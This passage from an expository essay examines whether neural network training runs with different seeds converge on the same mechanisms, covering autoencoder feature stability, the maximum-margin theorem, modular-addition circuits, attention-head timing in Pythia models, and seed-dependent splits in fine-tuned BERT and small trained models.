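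All three networks give the correct output throughout training. If the buzzer is then disconnected and a machine breaks down, they output 0.5, 1 and 0. The third network fails to detect the fault because its output depends entirely on the buzzer. An equilibrium explanation accounts for a + b = 1, but only the starting point of training explains why the light has no effect on this network's output. The conserved quantity made no difference to the earlier network's behaviour, but here it determines what the network does when the two signals disagree.

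### Choosing a grain

Which outcomes count as the same depends on the question. Most questions about a learned mechanism concern its algorithm, so networks that use the same algorithm can be grouped together even if their neurons are in a different order. The order is irrelevant, for example, to why a network adds by carrying digits. It would matter to someone asking why neuron 57 handles the carrying rather than neuron 58, but that is probably a chance result of the random seed.

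A model's behaviour on new inputs is good evidence about its algorithm, since a stored table fails on sums it doesn't contain. But behaviour can't distinguish between two procedures that are both always right.

Researchers often decide how finely to distinguish outcomes without saying so. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging a result over several seeds treats the differences between seeds as noise rather than as something to explain. That may be the right choice, but it should be a deliberate one. If half the fault detectors in a batch follow the light and half follow the buzzer, averaging gives each signal a weight of 0.5, though perhaps no network in the batch works that way.

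Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should leave out detail, like a map, which would be useless if it were as detailed as the world. But they mainly want to predict broad statistics of training, and a level of detail that is enough to predict the loss can be far too coarse to show which signal a network relies on.

### Can a coarse enough grain make anything converge?

A coarse enough description can make all training runs count as reaching the same outcome, since every run ends with a network that has some loss, but a coarser description answers fewer questions. "a + b = 1" describes every fault detector, so it can't explain why one of them ignores the light. Explaining that by convergence requires showing that runs converge even under a description that separates the light from the buzzer. In this example they don't, unless the recipe makes a − b small at the start.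 If the program draws both weights with a spread of 0.01, nearly every run ends very close to (0.5, 0.5), and an equilibrium explanation is available under the finer description too. The recipe produces this convergence, which no choice of description could have done.

Besides deciding in advance how finely to describe the outcome, a researcher can check whether networks trained on a different task, or not trained at all, would also count as having reached it. If they would, we learn nothing about this training from the outcome. "Returns its input unchanged" passes this check, because a two-weight network trained to double its input would end with weights whose product is 2 rather than 1.

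### When the measuring tool has a seed of its own

Comparing representations or algorithms requires a tool for reading them, and the tool can introduce differences that aren't in the networks. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder. At a given layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope each one stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

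The autoencoder also starts from random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' initial weights. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features, and two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

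On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. About 52% of features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%). Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text).

Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

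Whether these features count as unstable again depends on how finely we compare them. Individual features rarely reappeared from one autoencoder to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the model's internal space each time. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a plane. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the explanation can work, but doesn't show that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

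The design of the tool matters too. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features (0.3%) and 81% stable ones, but it rebuilt the model's activity less accurately. A researcher could therefore make two networks look more alike by choosing a less accurate tool. Still, the agreement is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stable features disappeared, even though an automatic system could still describe the features plausibly.

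Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They varied the dictionary size and the training data instead of the seed, using two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues think that language models are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that small dictionaries pick up the most common ones first. That would explain why a core of features is stable, but many other features still depend on the autoencoder's training.

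In each case, the autoencoders were trained on the same model. Comparing two separately trained models is harder, because their neurons may be in different orders, so a direction in one needn't correspond to the same direction in the other. Researchers can match features by the inputs that activate them, but they still need to know how much autoencoders trained on the same model differ. If autoencoders for two different models share 70% of their features, and two autoencoders for the same model share 75% by the same measure, most of the apparent difference between the models comes from the autoencoders.

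## Where most training runs converge

For a linear classifier, one simple kind of network, there is a proof that separate training runs agree, so nobody has to match up their features to find out. The classifier multiplies each input signal by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. A set of training examples is linearly separable if at least one setting of the weights puts every example in the right class. Usually infinitely many settings do, and the proof shows which one training moves toward.

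### The maximum-margin theorem

The margin of a classifier is the distance from the boundary between its two classes to the closest training example. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, whatever weights it starts from.

Doubling every weight leaves the boundary where it is, so the boundary depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their signs and their sizes relative to one another. This matters because the weights themselves never settle. The logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, is

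log(1 + e^(−u))

for one example, where u is the total, with its sign flipped if the right answer is negative. The loss keeps falling as u grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by making the weights larger.

The theorem has three conditions. The examples must be linearly separable. The loss must be smooth, fall steadily towards zero and, for large u, shrink like e^(−u). The step size must stay below a limit that depends on the loss and the data. The theorem sets no condition on the starting weights, so it has no exception like the population with no males.

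The first part of the proof shows that a run can't get stuck. Each example pulls the weights at least partly towards any setting that classifies every example correctly, so the pulls can never cancel out, and the slope of the loss is never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the slope towards zero, so the weights must grow without limit while the loss falls towards zero.

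As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary increasingly determine their direction. Suppose the weights have length 10, and one example lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 2. Their totals are 10 and 20, so their pulls are roughly in the ratio e^(−10) to e^(−20), and the closer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. This ratio increases as the weights grow, so eventually only the closest examples affect the direction. The starting weights are a fixed amount in a sum that grows without limit, so their share of it goes to zero. The direction therefore becomes a combination of the closest examples alone, which is the mathematical condition that identifies the largest margin.

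This is a complete equilibrium explanation, and it also shows what would change the outcome. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular training method that adapts the step size for each weight, leads to a different direction, and that changing one weight at a time favours a different measure of the margin.

### How slowly the start fades

Suppose a network detects faulty machines using a warning light and a buzzer, each of which reads +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. The network classifies a machine as faulty if a · light + b · buzzer is positive. In training, the two signals always agree. When training minimized the squared error, a run that started from (a, b) = (−0.5, 0.5) ended with a network that ignored the light.

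With the loss e^(−u), which the theorem also covers, and infinitely small steps, the same start gives

a + b = log(2t + 1)

a − b = −1

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time t | Weight on the light | Weight on the buzzer | Light's weight relative to the buzzer's | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 51% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.30 | 4.30 | 77% | 0.0005 |
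| 1 million | 6.75 | 7.75 | 87% | 0.0000005 |
| 1 billion | 10.21 | 11.21 | 91% | 0.0000000005 |

The run moves toward the direction with the largest margin, which gives both signals equal weight. But the gap between the weights, as a fraction of their sum, is 1/log(2t + 1), so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues prove that this 1/log t rate holds for almost every separable dataset, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late part of such a run as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. A network can therefore keep improving long after it classifies every training example correctly.

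An explanation of why a network trained until t = 1,000 relies more on the buzzer must therefore still mention its start. One effect of the start also persists however long training lasts. If the buzzer breaks and a faulty machine turns on only the light, the total is a − b = −1, and the network classifies the machine as sound. A network that started from (0.5, −0.5) would classify it as faulty. Both networks approach the same direction, but that direction gives a total of exactly zero when the signals disagree, so each network's tiny remaining difference from it determines the classification.

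*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains why the theorem matters in practice. Only some of the boundaries that fit the training examples also classify new examples well, and existing results guarantee that boundaries with large margins do. Together with the theorem, these results explain why training generalizes, meaning that the network does well on new examples.

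The conclusions are weaker for deeper networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that deep linear networks have the same tendency under the exponential loss. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the argument to the many nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), they also found that margins kept growing after networks classified every training picture correctly. But their theorem guarantees only that the direction of the weights meets certain necessary conditions for maximizing the margin. Many directions can meet these conditions, and the initial weights may determine which one a run approaches.

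### Sampling networks instead of training them

The theorem explains generalization partly by how gradient descent moves. According to the rival volume hypothesis, almost any method of fitting the training data would find a network that also does well on new data, because such networks take up most of the space of weight settings that fit.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, began by confirming that a network can fit its training data and still fail on test data. They trained small networks on 11 examples with a loss that also rewarded wrong answers on five test examples, and the networks learned to fit the 11 and fail on the five. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. This could be because gradient descent avoids them or because they are rare.

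Chiang and colleagues used a procedure called guess and check, in which a program draws all of a network's weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and it had to tell two kinds of picture apart after fitting between 2 and 32 examples. For 100 to 1,000 examples, the researchers used other methods that never calculate a slope. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, 2023) reports that the resulting networks classified new examples about as accurately as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent with small random batches.

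Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a network's answers were coin tosses, it would fit 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion draws, and each further example would double the expected number of draws. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, use this rate as a baseline when measuring how hard it is to fit the data by guessing. Like Chiang and colleagues, they used at most 32 examples, but they found that guessed networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the initial weights and scaled the loss. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on much larger datasets and found that typical solutions were often as good as trained ones or better.

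Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, although for their smallest design that number has about 23,000 digits. Their program sampled these networks, typically flipping three to nine weights at a time, and recorded each network's accuracy on training and test pictures. It lowered the chance of returning to combinations of accuracies it had already visited often. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally, they could work out how many networks had each combination from the size of these reductions.

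The table gives the results for the smallest network design on pictures of handwritten digits. The second column shows the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training pictures perfectly.

| Training pictures | Typical network that fits them | SGD | Gradient descent on all pictures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

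Two datasets, three designs and two training methods give twelve comparisons between trained and typical networks. The gap narrowed in all twelve when the number of pictures rose from 30 to 300, and in eight when the number rose from 300 to 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that with more data the typical solution approaches what SGD finds.

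The first part of this conclusion is secure, but the second depends on how one measures the gap. On the digits in the table, the typical network made about 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 training pictures, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Trained networks did better in every comparison at every size. Whether the gap would close with 60,000 pictures is unknown, and some of the counts for 600 pictures already took more than 600 hours. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that networks with only two possible values per weight may differ from ordinary ones.

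These experiments show what most low-loss solutions are like, but not which solutions most starting points lead to, and the two can differ greatly. Someone who expected training to produce a typical low-loss solution would have predicted 28.5% accuracy with 30 pictures, about half of what training runs achieve.

The hypothesis also makes the design of the network especially important. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that guess and check works because networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which often generalize if they fit the data. They could reproduce the finding of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to lack the preference for simple functions. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize*, proved that a network's shape also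 matters in matrix factorization, where a program fills in a table by multiplying smaller tables together. Guessed solutions generalized worse as the networks became wider, and better as they became deeper.

Even if typical solutions generalized as well as trained ones, that would explain only why trained networks perform well on new examples. It wouldn't explain which mechanism a network uses to do so.

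### Adding on a clock

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers often train small networks on a larger version of this task, with perhaps 113 hours, because they can work out the finished mechanism in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that such a network had learned trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combines sines and cosines to get the angle for a + b, and gives each possible answer c the score

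cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer scores 1, but if k = 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too small a difference. Using several frequencies solves this, because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for the same idea in other tasks, such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles of five cards. Each shuffle can be represented by a table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for doing one shuffle after the other. The circles in the clock task are a simple case. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that runs with different seeds all use methods from the family based on such representations, but that which representations a run learns, and in what order, is arbitrary. Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on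 shuffles and described a different algorithm, so the claim that all runs use this family of methods is open to dispute.

In the clock task, we can show why no general feature of training could favour one frequency. Suppose we relabel the numbers by multiplying each by 3 and wrapping around at 113. Sums still work, since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a circle with frequency k in the new labels has frequency 3k in the old ones. If the program draws the initial weights for every number in the same way and picks the training examples at random, relabelling doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so frequency k is as likely as frequency 3k. Because 113 is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by choosing a different multiplier, so all 56 distinct frequencies are equally likely.

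There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies. We can explain why a run uses circles by the features of the task and training that runs share, but to explain why it uses frequency 14 rather than 35, we have to refer to its initial weights or particular data.

Between these two levels, the architecture makes a difference. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two ways of using the circle. The method above is the Clock. In the Pizza, the network averages the positions of a and b and works from the midpoint, whose distance from the centre is

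|cos(πk(a − b)/113)|

on a clock with 113 hours. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and says little about the answer, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks that had to give both numbers equal attention tended to learn the Pizza. Some learned a mixture. The Clock therefore seems to be at best a local equilibrium, and an explanation of why a network uses it should mention the kind of attention.

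McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to part of the clock, and combining the groups leaves one answer. Their account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, which they confirmed for several designs. A description loose enough to fit everything would not have led to that prediction.

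Researchers can also exaggerate how much mechanisms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines circuits, the small sets of connections that are enough for a network to do a particular task. The researchers used a standard search program to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five of the Pythia language models. The circuits looked specialized for common or rare words, but each worked about as well on the other kind. A core that most of them shared gave at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words found different connections. So two training runs may produce the same mechanism even if a search finds different circuits in the resulting models.

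### The same heads at the same time

The clock networks are tiny and perform only one task. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tests whether language models also converge, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds each. It looks for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which helps predict the next one. Each head's score is the average share of its attention that goes from a token to the one just before it, measured on ten short stories.

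In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Trott compared how the score of the highest-scoring head rose in each pair of models. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads' scores rose faster and further.

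The heads' positions varied much more across seeds than their timing did. In the smallest models, for example, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, but its layer isn't, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

The correlations may make the timing look more exact than it is. The models have saved checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, but none in between, so two heads could form hundreds of steps apart and still appear to form at the same time. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them in the same way or at all.

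Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the whole pattern of development across four training runs of a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. The runs used the same kind of text but different initial weights and batch orders. At several checkpoints, they made many small random changes to each head's weights and recorded how the effects on the overall loss and on particular predictions varied together. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head, indicating how much that head helped or hindered the prediction of the token.

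Wang and colleagues then drew a map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together. Early in training, the map was a thin strip in which different kinds of token were mixed. By the end, word beginnings, word endings, numerals and repeated phrases each had their own region, and tokens that followed long runs of spaces stuck out like a fin. The map was much the same for all four seeds, although different heads did the same jobs in different seeds. Wang and colleagues compare the map to an animal's body plan.

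They warn that the method of drawing the map distorts distances, that the model is very small, and that the fin probably depends on how they divided text into tokens. The early agreement among the four models also may not show that they are organized alike inside. At the early checkpoint, 98.8% of the variation among tokens lay along one line, from tokens that most heads helped to predict to tokens that most heads opposed, and the models could agree on much of that just because they learned from the same text. The later agreement is more informative about their internal organization, since in all four models the second most important direction picked out the heads that deal with repeated phrases.

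### Why a sequence can converge

In both of these studies, the runs share a course of development as well as an end state. This shared course is a robust pattern, like the order in which language models learn the frequencies of single words, pairs and triples, so the sequence itself can have an equilibrium explanation.

An induction head helps a language model continue repeated phrases by finding an earlier appearance of the current token and predicting whatever came after it. In the standard circuit, this works only if a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already labelled each token with the one before it. The previous-token head is useful on its own, because the preceding token helps to predict the next one. But until the previous-token head works, small changes to the induction head hardly lower the loss, so the induction head's gradients are close to zero and training barely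 changes it. Under these conditions, a run from almost any starting point will develop the previous-token head first.

This explains the order by what each step requires, and we can test it the same way as the claim about grammatical heads. If we suppress the previous-token heads for the first 10,000 steps, induction heads should appear late in every run. If they appear on time, something else determines the order.

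The order of learning may have varied in the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied because the steps did not depend on one another. A clock network benefits somewhat from each frequency whether or not it has learned the others, so small differences in the initial weights can determine which it learns first. We should expect runs to share an order only where later steps depend on earlier ones.

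The explanation doesn't cover why previous-token heads form at step 1,000 rather than step 5,000, which must depend on the step size, the batches and the size of the model. It also doesn't cover which layer they form in, except that it must be earlier than the layer containing the induction heads.

### Do all networks learn the same representations?

Some researchers think convergence goes well beyond runs of one model. Simon and colleagues count this broader convergence as evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible. In one of their examples, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks also learn similar representations when they train on different sets of photographs or different tasks.

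In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the world behind the data. Their main evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models. For each picture in a captioned set, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured the models' agreement by how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models got better, but Huh and colleagues noted that the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

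How much convergence one finds depends on the measure. Simon and colleagues cite Gröger and colleagues (2026) for this criticism of the hypothesis. For example, suppose one model places a cat, a dog and a car at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so a measure that compares only nearest neighbors would show perfect agreement. A measure that compares distances would not, because the dog and the car are 2 apart in one model and 99 apart in the other.

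Some measures can even give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. Suppose two networks each represent 1,000 pictures, using 2,000 numbers per picture. Even if the numbers are random, some set of weights will almost certainly convert one network's numbers into the other's without error, so a measure that allows any such conversion would give the networks a perfect score. Wider networks therefore tend to score as more alike on this measure, whether or not they have learned the same thing.

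If training runs that differ only in their seed really do agree, that is good evidence that the starting point makes little difference, because the researcher has kept the data and architecture the same. This is compatible with explaining the agreement by the shared data and architecture, which are the natural places to look for whatever drives the runs to the same result.

The maximum-margin theorem applies to any initial weights, but Trott's nine seeds and the four seeds of Wang and colleagues cover only the initial weights drawn by a single recipe for each model. Such recipes normally keep the initial weights small, which was enough on its own to make the fault detectors agree. Finding out whether previous-token heads are a global or a local equilibrium would require training models from unusual initial weights, such as much larger ones or the final weights of a model trained on something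 else.

When the architecture and the data differ as well, shared architecture can't fully explain convergence, but the data may have more in common than it appears. According to Simon and colleagues, many kinds of image and sound have similar statistical patterns, and word frequencies follow nearly the same law in many languages. Photographs and captions also describe the same world, so dogs and leads often appear together in both. Simon and colleagues think universal representations may ultimately come from this shared structure. If so, convergence between a vision model and a language model depends as much on what people photograph and write about as on the networks.

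Networks can also agree before they have learned anything. In a very wide layer of neurons with random weights, the similarity between the layer's responses to two pictures is an average over thousands of neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average is almost the same for every random draw of the weights. The starting weights therefore make little difference to the similarity, but training doesn't explain the agreement.

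Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same width would show how much of the trained networks' agreement comes from training. To test the role of the data, researchers could change which things appear together in the training text and pictures. If dogs appear mostly with anchors, and models trained on this data represent the two as closely related whatever their seed or architecture, the data are driving the convergence.

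## Where training runs split, and when the split is decided

Separate training runs can produce networks that give the same outputs on every input of the kind they were trained on but different outputs on others, as the fault detectors did when the buzzer broke. Much larger networks split in the same way. By training them many times, researchers have measured how often they split and have begun to work out when in training the split is decided.

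### Fine-tuned classifiers in separate valleys

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compares 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights. Their random seeds changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

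A model can do well on this task with a shortcut, such as answering "yes" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. The shortcut fails when the first sentence says that the dog scared the cat and the second says that the cat scared the dog. Juneja and colleagues tested the models on pairs like this.

They also asked which models lay in the same valley of the loss. (Researchers often call the valley itself a basin.) One way to check is to mix the weights of two models, w_A and w_B, in different proportions. The barrier between them is the largest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of

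L(αw_A + (1 − α)w_B) − αL(w_A) − (1 − α)L(w_B)

In the one-weight network with valleys at −1 and +1, an equal mixture sits on the ridge at 0, so the barrier is 0.25. Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. If the loss along the line goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, there is no barrier between the ends, but the bump in the middle makes the convexity gap 0.1.

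Grouping the models by their convexity gaps produced two clusters. The team did the same with 100 models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and with 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives the average scores.

| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? Ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
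| The same task, misleading pairs (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Do two questions match? Ordinary pairs (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| The same task, pairs with rearranged words (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? Sentences from new sources (correlation with the right answers) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On the first task, the 12 models in the smaller cluster were nearly always misled by shared words. The other 88 were still wrong about 70% of the time, but they tended to use a shortcut that requires some grasp of grammar, which was to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, as if "If the dog barked, the cat ran" implied that the dog barked.

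The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. The two clusters of question models differed only slightly on rearranged questions, and Juneja and colleagues accept that this test may not capture the real difference between the clusters. On the grammar task, the smaller cluster contained only one model. That model is interesting mainly because the 48 runs apparently differed only in the order of the data, so the starting point can't explain why one of them ended up in a different cluster.

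Juneja and colleagues also tried training the final layer alone first. Its loss has only one valley, so every run should begin the rest of fine-tuning from about the same place. This removed most of the clustering, which suggests that differences early in fine-tuning helped cause it. But the models' scores on misleading pairs shifted only slightly, so being in different valleys can't be the whole reason their behaviour differed.

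### Abilities with two peaks

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that many of these jumps come from training only one model of each size. They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of models could add the longer numbers and another mostly couldn't, with few in between.

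Suppose failed runs score 0% on an addition test and successful ones score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 30% to 50% to 70% as models grow. The average score rises steadily from 27% to 45% to 63%, but someone who trains one model of each size may see a leap from 0% to 90%. In that case, the larger model can add and the smaller one can't partly because of chance differences between the two runs.

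Size still matters, because a model can be too small to succeed whatever its seed. In a similar task, models had to count from one number to another over longer ranges than they had seen in training. Every one-layer model failed, however wide it was, although all of them did almost perfectly at the trained lengths. About a quarter of the two-layer models failed. We can therefore explain a one-layer model's failure without knowing its seed, but we need the seed to explain why a particular two-layer model failed.

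The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the digit that each model found hardest. They checked this because their scoring of the answers could have produced the peaks. One wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong, so a small difference between models can look like a large one, whereas the loss has no such threshold.

They found a similar split in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each version on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. At 10%, the versions split into two groups. One still scored close to zero, mostly because it didn't answer in the required form, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions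 scored around 25% or higher. A larger model reached that level with only 10%.

The choice of recipe can therefore make runs that would have split nearly all reach the same outcome. But these 80 versions shared most of their initial weights, so the results show how often each outcome occurs when one particular model is restarted, not when new ones are trained from scratch.

More suitable data didn't always remove the split. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" This example fits both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Zhao and colleagues added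 statements whose structure encouraged the correct rule. When these made up 90% of the mixture, most six-layer models got every test question that distinguished the rules right, but some got every one wrong. Even at 100%, a few runs learned the wrong rule.

### Looking inside models that follow different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether such a split is visible inside the models. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, such as "(())()", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore learn to check the nesting or just compare the two counts. Strings such as ")(" distinguish the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

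All the networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On the new strings, most networks closely followed one rule or the other. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the settings.

Li and colleagues then looked at the attention heads while the networks processed ordinary strings. Some heads distinguished positions where too many parentheses had closed from the other positions in the string. Networks with such a head were more likely to check nesting on the new strings, so one could often predict a network's rule without testing it on a string where the rules give different answers.

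The heads weren't always part of the mechanism. The researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, which destroys any such pattern. Networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule. Those with the other, more common type became better at it, so these heads had been interfering. They may be a side effect of learning to check nesting. An attention pattern can therefore indicate which outcome a run reached without showing how the finished network works.

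Biderman and colleagues combine these three studies and write that clusters of behaviour near emergence thresholds correspond to different valleys and different internal mechanisms. This is plausible, but the evidence for valleys comes from fine-tuned BERT models, where the link to behaviour is loose. The evidence about attention comes from small networks trained from scratch, where the most visible internal difference often isn't the mechanism.

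### Two rules that never disagree in training

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built a task in which two rules always give the same answer during training. Each document assigns values to items and later changes some of those values. The model has to give the current value of one item. The old value appears several times and the new value only once, so the rules "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" are both right.

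To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited finished documents. They replaced all but one copy of the old value with the new value, so the old value became rare while the new value remained the latest. They recorded how often the edit moved the model towards the old value. A result near 1 means the model favours rare values, a result near 0 means it favours repeated ones, and 0.5 means it has no consistent preference.

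They trained three models with different seeds under each of 25 conditions, varying how often the old value appeared and how far the last change was from the question. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate, but in 13 of the conditions the three results spanned more than 0.3. In the most extreme condition they were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. A researcher who had only the first or only the last of those three models would have had overwhelming evidence about that model, but would have been wrong to generalize from it to the training recipe.

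The timing of learning was much more consistent, and different seeds reached the same stage at similar times, as with Trott's previous-token heads. At first, the models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. They learned to look up the right item before step 1,000 if the old value appeared 16 times, but only around step 6,000 if it appeared three times.

Liao and Liang's averages seem to support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one. With three copies of the old value, the average over 15 runs was 0.479, but with twelve copies it was 0.962, which is possible only if nearly all of those runs favoured the rare value. The two rules fit the training data equally well in both cases, so repetition must have affected which one the models learned.

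Runs do not necessarily split when two rules fit the data equally well. Many settings of the weights gave the fault detectors zero loss, but nearly all the detectors that started with small weights ended at the same setting.

### Counting the parts of a circuit

Two networks that give the same answers may need different numbers of parts to produce them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate.

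To find which units carry the answer, He and colleagues ran a network on two sequences separately. They then copied the activations of a few units from one run into the other and checked whether the output changed to match the run they had copied from. They defined a network's circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. The circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

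They also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and the other five models each needed two. This difference may not come from the seed, because GPT-2 small had a different training recipe. When He and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

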